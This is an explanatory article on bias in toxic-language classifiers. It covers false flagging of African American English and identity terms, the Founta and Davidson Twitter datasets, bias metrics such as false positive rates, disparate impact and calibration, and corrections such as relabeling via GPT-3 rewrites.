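# Relabeling, data filtering and ensembles for reducing bias in toxic language detection

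## Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless posts

Toxic language detection automatically sorts online posts into toxic and non-toxic. "Toxic" covers rude, offensive, abusive and hateful text, as labelled by each dataset's annotators. Social media companies use these classifiers in moderation, but the classifiers are known to flag harmless posts that mention a minority group, contain a swear word, or use African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans. The people who write these posts often belong to the groups that moderation is meant to protect.

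Researchers have tried to reduce bias in toxicity classifiers in three ways: changing training labels that look wrong, training on a filtered part of the data, and combining several models. The source of the bias determines which of these can work.

### How developers build and score a classifier

A developer building a toxicity classifier collects tens of thousands of posts and pays annotators to label each one. The developer then takes a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of unlabelled text, and fine-tunes it, adjusting its internal weights until its predictions match the labels. The developer keeps some of the labelled posts, often 10 or 20%, out of training to use as a test set. The test score measures how often the classifier agrees with the annotators, so a classifier that copies their systematic errors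 will score well.

The usual measures all come from four counts. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 posts:

| | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic (400) | 360 | 40 |
| Labelled non-toxic (600) | 60 | 540 |

- Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier gets right: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that carry a toxic label: 360 of 420, or 86%.
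- Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier catches: 360 of 400, or 90%.
- F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), here 88%. It is high only when both are high.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic posts that the classifier flags: 60 of 600, or 10%.

Overall figures can hide a high error rate in a small group of posts. Suppose 20 of the 600 harmless posts are in AAE and the classifier flags 10 of them. The FPR for AAE is then 50%, compared with under 9% for the other harmless posts, but fixing all ten errors would raise overall accuracy by only one percentage point. Studies of bias therefore compute the FPR separately for each group of texts.

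Test sets also contain a much higher share of toxic posts than the platforms do. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) reports that abusive posts make up between 0.1% and 3% of posts on Twitter, depending on the type of abuse. If 3% of posts were toxic, the classifier in the table would flag 27 toxic posts and 97 harmless ones in every thousand, so nearly four in five flags would be mistakes.

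### Lexical and dialectal bias

Lexical bias is a classifier's tendency to label a text toxic because it contains certain words. Sorting these words into three groups is useful because each group needs different treatment.

Identity mentions (NOI, for non-offensive identity) are neutral words for minority groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim", that can lead a classifier to flag a harmless post. In the standard example, from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

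Possibly offensive identity words (OI) are slurs and reclaimed slurs, whose offensiveness depends on who says them and how. For example, "Wussup, n\*gga!" is a friendly greeting between many speakers of AAE but can be an insult from an outsider.

Swear words (ONI, for offensive non-identity) are profanities tied to no social group, as in "that was a f\*cking great film".

Dialectal bias is the tendency to call a text toxic because it shows features of a dialect. For example, "I be tripping bruh" contains no slurs or profanity, but it does contain the habitual "be", a well-known grammatical marker of African American English (AAE). In practice, dialectal bias overlaps with bias against particular words. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports how Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, rated a few phrases. "I saw his ass yesterday"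 scored 95% and "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, although "his ass" is an AAE way of saying "him". Because "ass" is also a swear word, the score alone cannot show whether the classifier reacted to the dialect or the profanity.

To measure dialectal bias at scale, researchers need to know which posts are in AAE. Almost all of them rely on one automatic model, from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett et al. took 59.2 million geolocated tweets that 2.8 million users sent in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the shares of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it came from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these shares over each user's tweets to get four numbers per user, π<sub>u</sub>.

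The model treats every tweet as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each demographic category, and each word comes from one of them. The mixture for a tweet, θ<sub>m</sub>, follows a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of proportions) centred on π<sub>u</sub>. Fitting the model to the data shows which words go with which category. The fitted model can then estimate how much of any tweet's language belongs to AAE or to white-aligned English (WAE). Since each tweet has its own mixture, someone in a mostly black neighbourhood can write a tweet that scores low for AAE. Researchers commonly count a tweet as AAE if its AAE proportion is above 80%.

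Blodgett and colleagues checked their model against known features of African American English (AAE). Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely under the AAE vocabulary as under the others, and the construction in "I be tripping" was about 12 times as common in the AAE-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. So the model does detect a dialect, but it is a much weaker guide to race. Not all African Americans speak AAE, not all AAE speakers are African American, and Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the model's AAE score and users' self-reported race.

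### The two Twitter datasets

Most experiments on correcting these biases use one of two collections of tweets. The rarity of toxic posts shaped both collections, because a random sample contains few toxic posts and paying people to label thousands of harmless tweets is expensive.

The larger one, the Founta dataset, consists mostly of tweets drawn at random from the Twitter stream (87.5%). Founta and colleagues chose the rest from tweets that had strongly negative sentiment and contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. After spam is removed and the abusive and hateful classes are combined into one toxic class, the released version has about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets.

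In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) used Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate terms, to find Twitter users who had tweeted those terms. They downloaded the users' timelines and sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. Some tweets were included because they contained innocent words such as "bird" and "charlie". At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. Only about 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech, while about 76% were labelled offensive.

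The effect on the vocabulary shows in counts from *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022), which searched both datasets for 1,532 slurs and 298 profanities. The dialect figures in the table come from *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021), which used a lower threshold of 60% for counting a tweet as AAE, to include more AAE tweets.

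| | Founta | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets containing a slur or profanity | 32% | 99% |
| Tweets in AAE | 1,265 | 4,878 |
| AAE tweets labelled toxic | 84% | 98% |
| Standard American English tweets labelled toxic | 26% | 80% |

A rule that flags only tweets containing a listed word would have a precision of 83%, a recall of 82% and an accuracy of 89% on the Founta dataset, according to Yin and Zubiaga's counts, with spam counted as non-toxic. Because the rule is this accurate, a classifier trained on the dataset is likely to learn something close to it. But the rule would wrongly flag about 5,500 non-toxic tweets that contain a listed word. In the Davidson dataset, it would flag nearly everything, because the collection method left only 220 tweets without a listed word.

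Keyword collection also skews the mix of dialects in a dataset. AAE makes up about a fifth of the Davidson dataset and between 1 and 2% of the Founta dataset. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) attribute the excess to the Hatebase word list, in which some terms common among AAE speakers occur far more often on Twitter than the other terms. Searching for the list therefore returns a great deal of AAE, all of it containing a supposed hate term, and leaves out the ordinary AAE that would balance these tweets. More generally, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that biases were most notable in datasets built by focused rather than random sampling.

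Labelling adds further errors. Annotators saw single tweets and had to guess at the speaker and the situation. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, but some still seem to have judged by individual words. A tweet that called for a boycott of the "redskins" name as racist was labelled hate speech. The instructions for the Founta dataset arguably encouraged annotators to judge this way. They define abusive language to include rude language using profanity that can "show intense emotion", so an annotator who followed them exactly could mark an enthusiastic film review containing profanity as abusive. Nearly half of the Founta annotators (48%) came from Venezuela and about 10% from the United States, so it is doubtful that many knew AAE well.

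### What the first audits found

Two studies from 2019 established the dialect problem. In one, Sap and colleagues found that a tweet's African American English (AAE) score correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta dataset (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The Davidson classifier wrongly called 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. For "abusive" in the Founta dataset, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

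The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%) because almost every AAE tweet in that dataset is labeled toxic. This also makes the 46.3% FPR less reliable, since an FPR computed on so few tweets labeled non-toxic can vary a lot by chance. By Halevy and colleagues' figures, the whole dataset has roughly 100 such AAE tweets, and their own test set had about a dozen.

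When Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets from outside the training data, tweets in African American English were more than twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be labeled offensive or abusive. In a separate set of tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely as those by white participants to be labeled offensive. Neither set has toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that neither group is more toxic on average, as the study acknowledges.

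In 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-count classifiers on five datasets and compared their predictions for 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in African American English (AAE) and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. All five classifiers assigned at least some kinds of abuse to the AAE group's tweets more often. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 17% of the AAE group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other group's. The one trained on the Founta dataset labeled 18% of the AAE group's tweets abusive, compared with 8% of the other group's.

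They also tested whether vocabulary alone explained the gap, by comparing tweets that all contained "n\*gga", or all contained "b\*tch". Differences remained in most of the separate classes, and they concluded that the bias tends to persist. But when the hateful class is added to the offensive or abusive one, the Davidson and Founta classifiers label about 99% of the tweets with either word as toxic in both groups. For a system that only decides between toxic and non-toxic, dialect therefore made almost no further difference once a tweet contained one of these words. This suggests that a good part of the apparent dialectal bias is lexical bias against words that AAE speakers use more. Lexical bias cannot explain all of it, since the test covers only two words, both of them extreme.

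Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that current open moderation models, like these older classifiers, still judge largely by surface form.

### Lopsided samples and wrong labels

Two faults in the data can produce the same false positive. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, places one at the sampling stage and the other at annotation.

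A surface feature is spuriously correlated with a label when the two are linked in the data but the feature is not part of what the label is meant to record. This can happen even when every label is correct. In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly a tenth of comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic, and the classifier learned to associate the word with toxicity. Without changing any labels, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to bring the identity terms back into balance. On artificial test sentences about identity groups, the classifier's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random toxic sentence above a random non-toxic one) rose slightly, from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages lowered it to 0.946. Performance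 on ordinary comments hardly changed.

Label bias is systematic error in the labels, such as annotators marking harmless African American English (AAE) as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links toxicity ratings to the raters' identities and beliefs. Sap and colleagues found that annotators called AAE tweets offensive less often when they were told the tweet's likely dialect. More data from the same annotators would not help, because the new labels would repeat the error.

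The two faults can occur together, and for AAE they almost certainly do. Annotators who misread AAE would produce a correlation like the 0.42 found between dialect and "offensive", but so would annotators who read AAE perfectly and saw only AAE tweets selected with a list of hate terms. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) likewise notes that even with perfect annotations, a classifier may learn to associate AAE with abuse. Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the text often lacks the information needed to determine the right label.

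The three corrections address different sources of bias. Relabeling changes training labels that look wrong, so it targets label bias. Filtering removes training posts that make a shortcut too easy to learn. This can weaken a spurious correlation, but the remaining posts keep their original labels, including any wrong ones. Ensembles add a second model, which is either a deliberately simple one that absorbs the spurious correlation during training or a specialist in AAE that makes up for how little ordinary AAE the general classifier has seen. Like the general classifier, the specialist learns what counts as toxic from the original annotators.

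## Measuring the bias before and after a correction

Before choosing a correction, a developer needs to know which harmless posts the classifier flags and whether the sample or the labels are causing the bias. Repeating the same measurements afterwards shows whether the correction worked. Each of the usual measurements can mislead, and there are good examples in the main comparison of the three corrections, Zhou's master's thesis *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2020). Zhou tried relabeling, filtering and a two-model ensemble on the Founta dataset, with a test set of 12,893 tweets, and also published the work with colleagues as a conference paper in 2021.

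### Correlation in the training data

The cheapest measurement needs no classifier. The developer marks every post that contains a word from a given list and computes the Pearson correlation between that mark and the toxic label. If p<sub>w</sub> is the share of posts with a listed word, p<sub>t</sub> the share labelled toxic and p<sub>wt</sub> the share that are both, the correlation is

r = (p<sub>wt</sub> − p<sub>w</sub>p<sub>t</sub>) / √(p<sub>w</sub>(1 − p<sub>w</sub>) · p<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>))

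The measure is 0 when the words carry no information about the label and 1 when the two always occur together. For dialect, Zhou replaced the yes-or-no mark with the dialect model's estimated probability of African American English (AAE).

In the Founta dataset, Zhou found correlations with the toxic label of 0.04 for identity mentions (NOI), 0.26 for slurs and reclaimed slurs (OI), 0.67 for swear words (ONI) and 0.41 for AAE. The correlation is much lower for slurs than for swear words because slurs are rarer. They occur in only 4% of the test tweets, while swear words occur in a quarter. Since 37% of all tweets are labelled toxic, the correlation for slurs could not exceed 0.28 even if every tweet with a slur were labelled toxic, so the observed 0.26 is close to the maximum.

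A developer should also compute what share of the posts containing a word are labeled toxic. This share does not depend on the word's frequency in this way. For the same dataset, *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports shares of 97% for "n\*gga", 95% for "f\*ck", 92% for "ass" and 76% for "black".

Both figures describe the data, and the bias of a classifier trained on that data may not change with them, so only a test of the trained classifier can show whether its bias fell. Zhou trained one classifier on the third of the tweets that a model had found easiest to learn. In that subset, the correlation with the toxic label was higher than in the full dataset for all three word groups. Yet the classifier flagged fewer harmless tweets with identity mentions (5.9%, against 10.2% for the uncorrected classifier) and fewer with swear words (60.3% against 64.7%).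 AFLite, an algorithm that discards the tweets simple classifiers predict correctly, lowered the swear-word correlation from 0.67 to 0.60, but the resulting classifier flagged slightly more harmless tweets with swear words than the uncorrected one (68.0% against 64.7%).

### False positive rates and the tweets behind them

The usual test is the FPR within a group g of posts:

FPR<sub>g</sub> = FP<sub>g</sub> / (FP<sub>g</sub> + TN<sub>g</sub>)

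Here FP<sub>g</sub> is the number of the group's non-toxic posts that the classifier flags, and TN<sub>g</sub> is the number it doesn't flag. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* measured dialectal bias this way, and Zhou followed that paper in measuring bias tied to both dialect and particular words.

Some groups contain very few posts labelled non-toxic. Zhou gives the size of each word group but not the number of non-toxic tweets in it. Readers can work that number out from the percentages, because each is an average over three training runs tested on the same tweets. If a group has n non-toxic tweets, the average must be a whole number divided by 3n.

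Every false positive rate that Zhou reports for slurs is 85.71%, 83.33% or 71.43%. The smallest number of non-toxic tweets that fits all three rates is 14, which makes the rates 36, 35 and 30 out of 42. The F1 scores rule out 28, which would also fit. If 28 of the 553 tweets in the group were non-toxic and a classifier flagged 24 of them, its F1 could not exceed 97.8%, but Zhou reports 98.8% or more for most classifiers. With 14 non-toxic tweets, a classifier that flagged 12 of them and caught every toxic tweet would have an F1 of 98.90%, the score Zhou reports for AFLite.

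The same calculation gives 293 non-toxic tweets for identity mentions, 205 for swear words, and 394 or a multiple of 394 for AAE. Each interval in the table is a 95% range for a rate measured on that many tweets.

| Group | Tweets in the test set | Non-toxic tweets (inferred) | Flagged by the uncorrected classifier | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity mentions (NOI) | 602 | 293 | 30 | 10.2% | 7–14% |
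| Slurs and reclaimed slurs (OI) | 553 | 14 | 12 | 85.7% | 60–96% |
| Swear words (ONI) | 3,236 | 205 | about 133 | 64.7% | 58–71% |
| African American English (AAE) | not given | 394 | about 66 | 16.8% | 13–21% |

These counts are inferences, which a direct count from Zhou's released code and data could confirm or correct. Later results on the same test set fit the figure of 14. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports slur rates of 81.0%, 78.6%, 76.2% and 71.4%, or 34, 33, 32 and 30 out of 42. Lu and colleagues report 78.57% and 80.95%, which also fit. Another of their rates, 74.52%, does not match any whole number out of 42 and may be a misprint.

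With 14 tweets, one tweet flagged in all three runs moves the rate by seven percentage points. The best and worst results for slurs in Zhou's comparison differ by only two tweets, which is too little to justify choosing one method over another. The standard deviations beside the rates cover only the variation between training runs. The uncorrected classifier's 85.71% has a standard deviation of 0.0 because it flagged 12 of the 14 tweets in every run, but another 14 harmless tweets with slurs could have given quite a different rate.

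The AAE rates rest on more tweets, but the uncertainty is still large compared with the effects. Zhou's relabeling brought the AAE rate down from 16.84% to 12.69%, the largest reduction in the comparison. That is about 66 tweets against 50, out of 394. For two rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, each measured on its own sample of n tweets, the standard error of the difference is

√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/n)

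The difference is 4.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to 9, so chance could explain it. If the true denominator were 788, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the evidence for a difference would be stronger.

The formula is a poor fit, however, because both classifiers labeled the same tweets. Some tweets are easy to classify and others are hard for almost any classifier, and a comparison on the same tweets cancels much of that variation. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the tweets on which the classifiers disagree and measures how unevenly those disagreements split. Suppose the relabeled classifier cleared 20 tweets that the uncorrected one had flagged, and flagged 4 new ones. The net change is 16 tweets, the standard error is only 1.2 points, and a split that uneven would rarely happen by chance (p ≈ 0.002). If it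 had instead cleared 50 and flagged 34 new ones, the net change would still be 16, but the standard error would be 2.3 points and the evidence of an improvement would be much weaker. Both cases give the same published rates, so anyone who compares corrections should keep the predictions for each tweet, which are needed to tell the cases apart.

Comparing F1 for AAE tweets across papers can also mislead. In their AAE column, Chuang and colleagues list an F1 of 92.3% for Zhou's uncorrected classifier and 95.9% for their own. The first figure is Zhou's score on the whole test set, while the second covers only AAE tweets, so the gap does not show that their classifier is better.

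### Disparate impact

Halevy and colleagues argue against relying on the FPR alone, because so few AAE tweets in these datasets carry a non-toxic label. Their test set from the Founta dataset had 117 AAE tweets, of which about 17 were non-toxic. Two of their simpler classifiers had AAE false positive rates of 23.5% and 29.4%, which correspond to 4 and 5 misclassified tweets.

The FPR is also unreliable because a classifier can lower it by flagging very little. Halevy and colleagues tested MinDiff, a training penalty meant to bring different groups' scores closer together. On the Founta dataset, classifiers trained with MinDiff had an average AAE false positive rate of 8.2%, compared with 22.9% for the uncorrected classifier. But their average F1 was 43%, compared with 90%, and they missed 53% of the AAE tweets labelled toxic. Results varied so widely across the ten training runs that some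 of the classifiers must have flagged almost nothing.

Halevy and colleagues therefore added disparate impact (DI), which compares how often a classifier gives each outcome to each group. With Ŷ = 1 for a tweet that the classifier flags, and SAE for Standard American English, the two versions are

DI<sub>toxic</sub> = P(Ŷ = 1 | AAE) / P(Ŷ = 1 | SAE)

DI<sub>non-toxic</sub> = P(Ŷ = 0 | AAE) / P(Ŷ = 0 | SAE)

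A value of 1 means equal treatment, and in practice people accept values from 0.8 to 1.2. A value above 1 in the toxic version, or below 1 in the non-toxic version, means that AAE tweets are treated worse. The calculation uses no toxicity labels, so it includes every AAE tweet in the test set, and annotators' mistakes in the test labels cannot distort it.

It is safer to compute both versions of the ratio, because they can suggest very different amounts of bias in the same classifier. On the Davidson dataset, the uncorrected classifier's toxic ratio was 1.23, barely outside the accepted range, while its non-toxic ratio was 0.10. When a classifier flags most tweets in both groups, the ratio of flagging rates cannot rise far above 1, but the few tweets it doesn't flag may nearly all come from one group.

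A more serious limitation is that disparate impact does not account for how toxic the tweets in each group are. A classifier that copied the Davidson labels perfectly (98% toxic for AAE, 80% for the other tweets) would have ratios of 1.23 and 0.10, the same as the trained classifier's. If the disparity comes from the way the tweets were collected, even a classifier that made no mistakes would fall outside the accepted range. Disparate impact is therefore more informative on posts that were not selected for their content, and the racial gap test applies a similar comparison to such posts.

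### When the test labels share the bias

The same annotators usually label both the training set and the test set, so a classifier that no longer repeats their mistakes will have correct predictions counted as errors.

A hypothetical test set contains 100 tweets in AAE, 50 toxic and 50 harmless, but the annotators labelled ten of the harmless ones toxic. Classifier A has learned this error and classifier B has not. They make the same predictions on the other 90 tweets.

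| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 50 toxic tweets, labelled toxic | 45 | 45 |
| Flags among 10 harmless tweets, labelled toxic | 10 | 0 |
| Flags among 40 harmless tweets, labelled non-toxic | 4 | 4 |
| F1 by the annotators' labels | 92% | 83% |
| F1 by correct labels | 83% | 91% |
| FPR by the annotators' labels | 10% | 10% |
| FPR by correct labels | 28% | 8% |

By the annotators' labels, B is nine points worse than A, although it is actually eight points better. The improvement doesn't show in the FPR either, because the FPR counts only tweets labeled non-toxic, and the ten tweets that A wrongly flags and B does not are labeled toxic. A correction for label bias can therefore work on the tweets it was meant to help, and the only visible change in the scores may be a lower F1.

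The Founta test set contains errors of this kind. Zhou found many, including the tweet "I wish I wasn't so annoying like I even piss myself off", which annotators had labelled toxic. Chuang and colleagues give an example in which a tweet that swears about a stinkbug is labelled toxic, and they count it as a success that both their classifiers flagged it. Annotators can also miss toxic language. Sabadin and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

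Zhou's relabeling lowered F1 on the full test set from 92.3% to 91.6%. The classifier could have scored lower because it unlearned label bias or because it became slightly worse at spotting abuse, and F1 alone is not enough to tell which.

Halevy and colleagues propose measuring the false negative rate for AAE, which is the share of AAE tweets labelled toxic that the classifier misses. Annotators labelled too many AAE tweets toxic, so Halevy and colleagues treat a rise in this rate as a possible sign that a classifier is unlearning the bias. To check, they read all 17 AAE tweets that their corrected classifier got wrong in one run and judged that the annotators had mislabelled six of them (35%).

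Ten of the 17 were tweets labelled toxic that the classifier had marked as non-toxic. The researchers agreed with the classifier on five of these and could not decide on two. The other three were toxic tweets that the dialect model had wrongly identified as AAE, including one that told Haitians to kill themselves. So a higher false negative rate can mean fewer wrongly flagged speakers, more missed abuse, or both. This evidence is limited because it comes from a few tweets, judged by the team that designed the method.

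Having new annotators relabel part of the test set would give a more reliable answer. They should start with the tweets on which the old and new classifiers disagree, because the other tweets cannot change which classifier scores better. The annotators should be familiar with the dialect, and they should not see which classifier flagged each tweet.

### Ranking, calibration and confident errors

The measures so far all depend on a single cut-off between toxic and non-toxic. But a classifier produces a probability, and a platform may, for instance, remove the highest-scoring posts automatically and send uncertain ones to human moderators. A correction can reduce bias in one range of scores while increasing it in another.

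Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured bias on Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million comments from news sites with ratings for toxicity and identity mentions. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 160,000 of them in three ways. Ordinary training gave all comments equal weight. Reweighting gave more weight to comments in small groups, where a group is an identity combined with a label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusted the weights during training to favour whichever group the model performed worst on.

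Surana then compared the models on 20,000 test comments, using these measures:

- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a random toxic comment with no identity mention scores higher than a random harmless comment that mentions the identity. A low value means that identity words push harmless comments up the ranking.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a random toxic comment mentioning the identity scores higher than a random harmless comment with no identity mention.
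- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the real frequencies. Of the comments given a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be toxic. Surana sorted comments into 15 bins by probability. If bin b holds n<sub>b</sub> of the n comments, with an average probability s<sub>b</sub> and a toxic share t<sub>b</sub>, then ECE = Σ (n<sub>b</sub>/n)·|t<sub>b</sub> − s<sub>b</sub>|.
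- The calibration gap is the ECE for comments that mention an identity minus the ECE for comments that mention none.

| Comments that mention | Measure | Ordinary | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| | Calibration gap | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| | Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Muslims | BPSN AUC | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
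| | Calibration gap | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| | Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gay and lesbian people | BPSN AUC | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| | Calibration gap | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |
| | Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Both corrections, reweighting and group DRO, reduced bias as measured by BPSN AUC for all eight identities that Surana tested. They also made the classifier more likely to miss abuse. BNSP AUC fell for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure it, for example from 0.948 to 0.830 for comments about white people under reweighting. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with group DRO.

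Reweighting improved the ranking but did not reliably improve decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ordinary classifier's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments with no identity mention. Reweighting raised that difference to 21.7 points, and raised the difference for comments that mention black people from 16.7 to 22.8 points. It reduced the differences for comments that mention Muslims and for those that mention gay and lesbian people.

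Reweighting also widened the calibration gap for all eight identities. Group DRO nearly closed the gap, but only by making the probabilities unreliable everywhere. The ECE for comments with no identity mention rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

ECE tends to come out too high in small samples, because random variation within a bin counts as error. Surana had 18,217 comments with no identity mention and only 83 that mention Jewish people, so part of the ordinary classifier's gap may reflect sample size. Sample size is a much less plausible explanation for the tripling under reweighting for comments about white people, because both classifiers scored the same 276 comments. Surana used a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test comments and recalculates the difference between two classifiers each time. This has the advantages of a paired test but does not account for variation between training runs.

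A moderation team would notice the confident false alarms first. The ordinary classifier scored none of the harmless comments in the table above 0.99, but both corrected classifiers scored some above it. The percentages correspond to very small counts. Under reweighting, they amount to about 7 of 183 harmless comments that mention white people, 5 of 202 that mention Muslims and 4 of 94 that mention gay and lesbian people. A threshold of 0.9 gives more cases to compare, with roughly 2 comments above it under ordinary training, 36 under reweighting and 28 under group DRO. One of them was "His skin is white like the Clintons", whose score rose from 0.91 to 0.99 under both corrections.

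Under reweighting, the mean score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129 even though a few of them moved close to one, because most moved towards zero. The mean alone would therefore have hidden these mistakes. Human review does not catch them either if moderators see only the uncertain cases. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments that the ordinary classifier was least certain about, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the error rate for comments that mention white people was still 11 percentage points higher than for comments with no identity mention.

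## Relabeling the training data

Relabeling changes the labels in the training data but not the model or the training procedure. The hard part is deciding which labels to change, because there is no list of correct labels to check them against.

*Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) proposed an early relabeling method called "massaging", which changes labels until two groups receive the unfavourable label equally often. To massage a toxicity dataset, a developer would train a preliminary classifier, rank the posts by its scores, and change labels in pairs. In each pair, the toxic-labelled African American English tweet with the lowest score becomes non-toxic, and the non-toxic tweet from the other group with the highest score becomes toxic. Starting with these borderline cases limits the loss of accuracy, and changing labels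 in pairs keeps the total number of toxic labels constant.

If the groups have n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> tweets, with toxic shares t<sub>A</sub> and t<sub>B</sub>, each pair of changes lowers t<sub>A</sub> by 1/n<sub>A</sub> and raises t<sub>B</sub> by 1/n<sub>B</sub>. The number of pairs needed to close the gap is therefore

M = (t<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub>) · n<sub>A</sub>n<sub>B</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub>)

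The Founta dataset has 1,265 AAE tweets, of which 84% are labelled toxic, compared with 26% of the other tweets, so M is roughly 720. Massaging would relabel about two thirds of the toxic AAE tweets as non-toxic and 720 harmless non-AAE tweets as toxic. That would be reasonable only if the AAE tweets in the dataset were actually no more toxic than the rest, which is doubtful since the tweets were partly selected for offensive words. Because a toxicity label is supposed to describe the post, massaging suits it less well than decisions such as hiring, where a developer may want equal outcomes for their own sake.

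### Relabeling through a rewrite

Zhou judged the tweets one at a time, assuming that an AAE tweet and its white-aligned English (WAE) version deserve the same toxicity label. If annotators labelled the AAE tweet toxic and the WAE version is harmless, the dialect probably caused the label. The procedure has four steps.

1. Select the training tweets that annotators labelled toxic and that the dialect model assigns to AAE. There were 8,260 of them.
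2. Rewrite each one in WAE. Zhou knew of no automatic translator for this pair of dialects, so GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, did the rewriting. Zhou placed four example pairs in front of each tweet and let the model continue the pattern.
3. Classify the rewrite with two models. One is the uncorrected classifier, trained on the original dataset. The other is an identical classifier trained on the rewritten tweets.
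4. If either classifier calls the rewrite non-toxic, change the original tweet's label to non-toxic. The tweet keeps its AAE wording, and the rewrite plays no further part.

The four example pairs come from the linguist Arthur Spears:

| AAE | WAE |
|---|---|
| Get your triflin' ass out of here. | Get your trifling self out of here. |
| I saw his ass yesterday. | I saw him yesterday. |
| His ass is gonna get fried. | He is gonna get fried. |
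| Wassup, n\*gga? | What's up bro? |

One example Zhou published is a tweet that complains about people who are bad at texting and ends "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass". Annotators had labelled it toxic. GPT-3 rewrote it, changing "bruh" to "bro" and "yo ass" to "you". The rewrite passed as non-toxic, so the original tweet went back into the training data with a non-toxic label. A classifier trained on enough tweets like this one can learn that "yo ass" often just means "you".

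The procedure changed 954 labels, which is 12% of the toxic AAE tweets and about 1% of the whole dataset. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 50 changed tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 92%, so by the researchers' own judgement between about 80 and 270 of the 954 changes were mistakes. The check covered only changed labels, so it doesn't show how many of the 7,306 labels the procedure left alone are wrong.

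| | Uncorrected | Relabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between AAE and the toxic label in the training data | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| FPR on AAE tweets | 16.84% | 12.69% |
| F1 on the whole test set | 92.33% | 91.64% |

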